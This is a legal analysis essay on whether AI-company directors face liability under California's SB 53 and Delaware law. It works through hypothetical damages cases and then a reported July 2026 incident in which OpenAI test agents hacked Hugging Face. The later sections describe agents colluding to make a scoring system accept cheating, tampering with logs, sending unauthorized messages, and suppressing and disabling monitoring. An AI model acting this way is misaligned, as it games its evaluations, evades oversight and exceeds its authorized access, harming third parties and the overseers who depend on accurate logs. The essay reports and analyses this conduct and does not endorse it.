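Suppose a judge puts the chance of the first at 80 percent, the chance of the second, given the first, at 70 percent, and the chance of the third, given the other two, at 50 percent. The chance that the test would have prevented the attack is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 percent. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so the stockholder would recover the $1 million and none of the $2 billion. The judge would not ordinarily award 28 percent of the $2 billion judgment, or $560 million. With chances of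 90, 90 and 70 percent, the combined chance would be about 57 percent, and the directors could owe the full $2 billion.

Judges rarely multiply percentages like this, but the arithmetic shows why a plausible story can fail. Delaware judges tend to resolve doubts about the amount of a loss against a disloyal director, but this helps a stockholder only once the stockholder has shown that the breach caused some loss.

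The directors have another answer under SB 53 itself, because the company could lawfully have dropped the promise and then released the untested model. The attack would have happened anyway, so breaking the promise arguably cost the company only the penalty. The stockholder could reply that the judge should ask what the company would probably have done, not what it could have done. Managers might have preferred running the test to announcing that they were abandoning it. The directors' answer would be strong if management had already drafted an amendment dropping the promise, but weak if nobody had thought of one before the lawsuit.

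On the safety-risk reading, the stockholder in case C could recover by showing that the directors consciously ignored the danger and that some step they should have taken, such as delaying the release, would probably have prevented the attack. The stockholder wouldn't have to connect the deaths to the missing test. The same would apply in case D if there were evidence of bad faith, but the case as described has none, so the stockholder recovers nothing.

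In case E there is such evidence, and the $2 billion could be recoverable on the safety-risk reading. The claim that the framework was too empty to be lawful would, on its own, support a much smaller recovery. If the company could have complied with the statute by adding a filter that stopped a tenth of dangerous requests, the lawful framework would probably not have stopped the attack either, so the penalty for the missing framework would be recoverable but the judgment would not.

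Even a full $2 billion judgment would be hard to collect. Few boards could pay it, and Delaware's corporation statute lets a company cover directors' legal expenses in a derivative suit but generally not a judgment against them. Directors' insurance has limits and commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing once a final court ruling establishes it, so both sides have a reason to settle. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement was less than an eighth of the judgment assumed here.

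### Lost share value

Suppose news of the attack also cuts the developer's market value by $30 billion in a week. The California Legislature excluded such a loss from property damage only "for the purposes of this chapter". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the current text of the RAISE Act, has an almost identical clause limited to "the purposes of this article".

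Those phrases limit the clause to the AI statutes, where it mainly keeps a minor incident that frightened investors from counting as a catastrophe. Directors' liability to their company comes from Delaware law, and both statutes preserve remedies under other law, so the clause gives the directors no defense to a derivative claim.

It would not help them much even if it did apply, because a derivative suit does not recover stockholders' losses on their shares. The company recovers the $2 billion it paid. Part of the $30 billion fall is the market's estimate of that payment, so awarding both would count part of the loss twice. Investors who bought shares because of a misleading safety statement might sue for their own losses under securities law, and the clause doesn't prevent that either.

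### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real event to these cases, and it most resembles case F. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents it was testing had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It had been running the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

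OpenAI also disclosed that one of its teams had noticed some of the behavior in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize its significance, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

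The outside investigation was narrower because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating, and that some tried to tamper with logs. The investigation was about the models' behavior, so it does not establish what OpenAI's directors knew.

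### Whether it was a critical safety incident

The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the provision on models that deceive their developer could plausibly apply. Jonathan Snow told legislators on 10 August that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, but OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish the two detailed reports until 26 August.

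The reports make his answer harder to defend. Tricking a scoring system may not count as subverting "controls or monitoring", but tampering with logs comes much closer to doing so. OpenAI also says the first unauthorized messages between agents occurred during a training run in May. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception cannot cover a training run, although sending an unauthorized message is not necessarily deceptive.

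The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A prosecutor could quote OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could answer that an attack with no known deaths and limited data loss does not show a materially greater risk of killing more than fifty people or doing $1 billion in damage.

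There is a reasonable argument that the July events met the definition, but no court or regulator is known to have accepted it. If they did, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it. The discovery date is disputed. OpenAI says its own monitoring led it to the agents and that it then told Hugging Face. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

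A later episode may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That behavior directly concerned monitoring and apparently did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. It is unclear whether it involved deception or showed enough additional risk.

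### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

Nobody has established that OpenAI broke its statutory framework. Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston argued over the summer that it had ignored a condition in its Preparedness Framework. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges more broadly that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company's internal policies can include many documents that SB 53 does not require it to follow.

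The Governance Framework is the first document to check for a broken promise, because OpenAI had designated it under SB 53 about six weeks before the attack. Running tests with reduced safeguards would violate the framework only if OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for that kind of test. The earlier misbehavior began about two weeks before the designation, so a court might have to consider two documents, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

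OpenAI's technical report would be more useful to a stockholder trying to prove causation. OpenAI concluded there that guardrails it already used in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If the framework had promised those guardrails for internal tests, the stockholder could link the broken promise to the loss much more easily than in case C. Without such a promise, the finding shows only that OpenAI had a useful safeguard and did not use it.

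Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while frontier models are being trained or evaluated. The request suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the law already requires this of every developer, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI had promised in its own framework.

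### Who has acted

No derivative suit over the attack is known, though one may exist. Stockholders often inspect company records before they file. A claim that the directors ignored warnings would need evidence that the warnings reached them, and none is public. The late-May observations apparently did not even reach everyone in the company who needed them. A claim that the board had no oversight system would also be difficult, because OpenAI has had a board-level safety and security committee since 2024. The stockholder would have to show that the committee existed only on paper or that the board had deliberately excluded internal testing from the committee's work.

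The directors' position is different for anything that happened after July, because they can hardly claim that they didn't know the company's agents could escape during testing. If the same weakness caused another attack, a judge would want to know what they had asked management to do about it. The measures OpenAI announced in August, including stricter isolation and more monitoring, would help the directors if the board had checked whether staff were carrying them out.

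Regulators have gone further. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of state attorneys general seeking more information from the company. On 16 November 2026, the California Department of Justice sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to a hundred unidentified parties, but named no director. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

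The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 may still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But the main theory is that OpenAI endangered the public by testing without adequate controls and that its assurances about the testing were misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

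According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. Counting each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation would bring the total to only $200,000, though a court might count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, which could cost the company far more.

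The monitoring systems and secure testing environments that California wants the court to order may matter more to OpenAI's directors than the money. If a judge orders them, OpenAI will be legally required to have them, whatever its framework promises. Its directors would then be in much the same position as Facebook's after the 2012 privacy order. If they knowingly let OpenAI ignore the court's order, they would be exposed to liability on any of the three readings.
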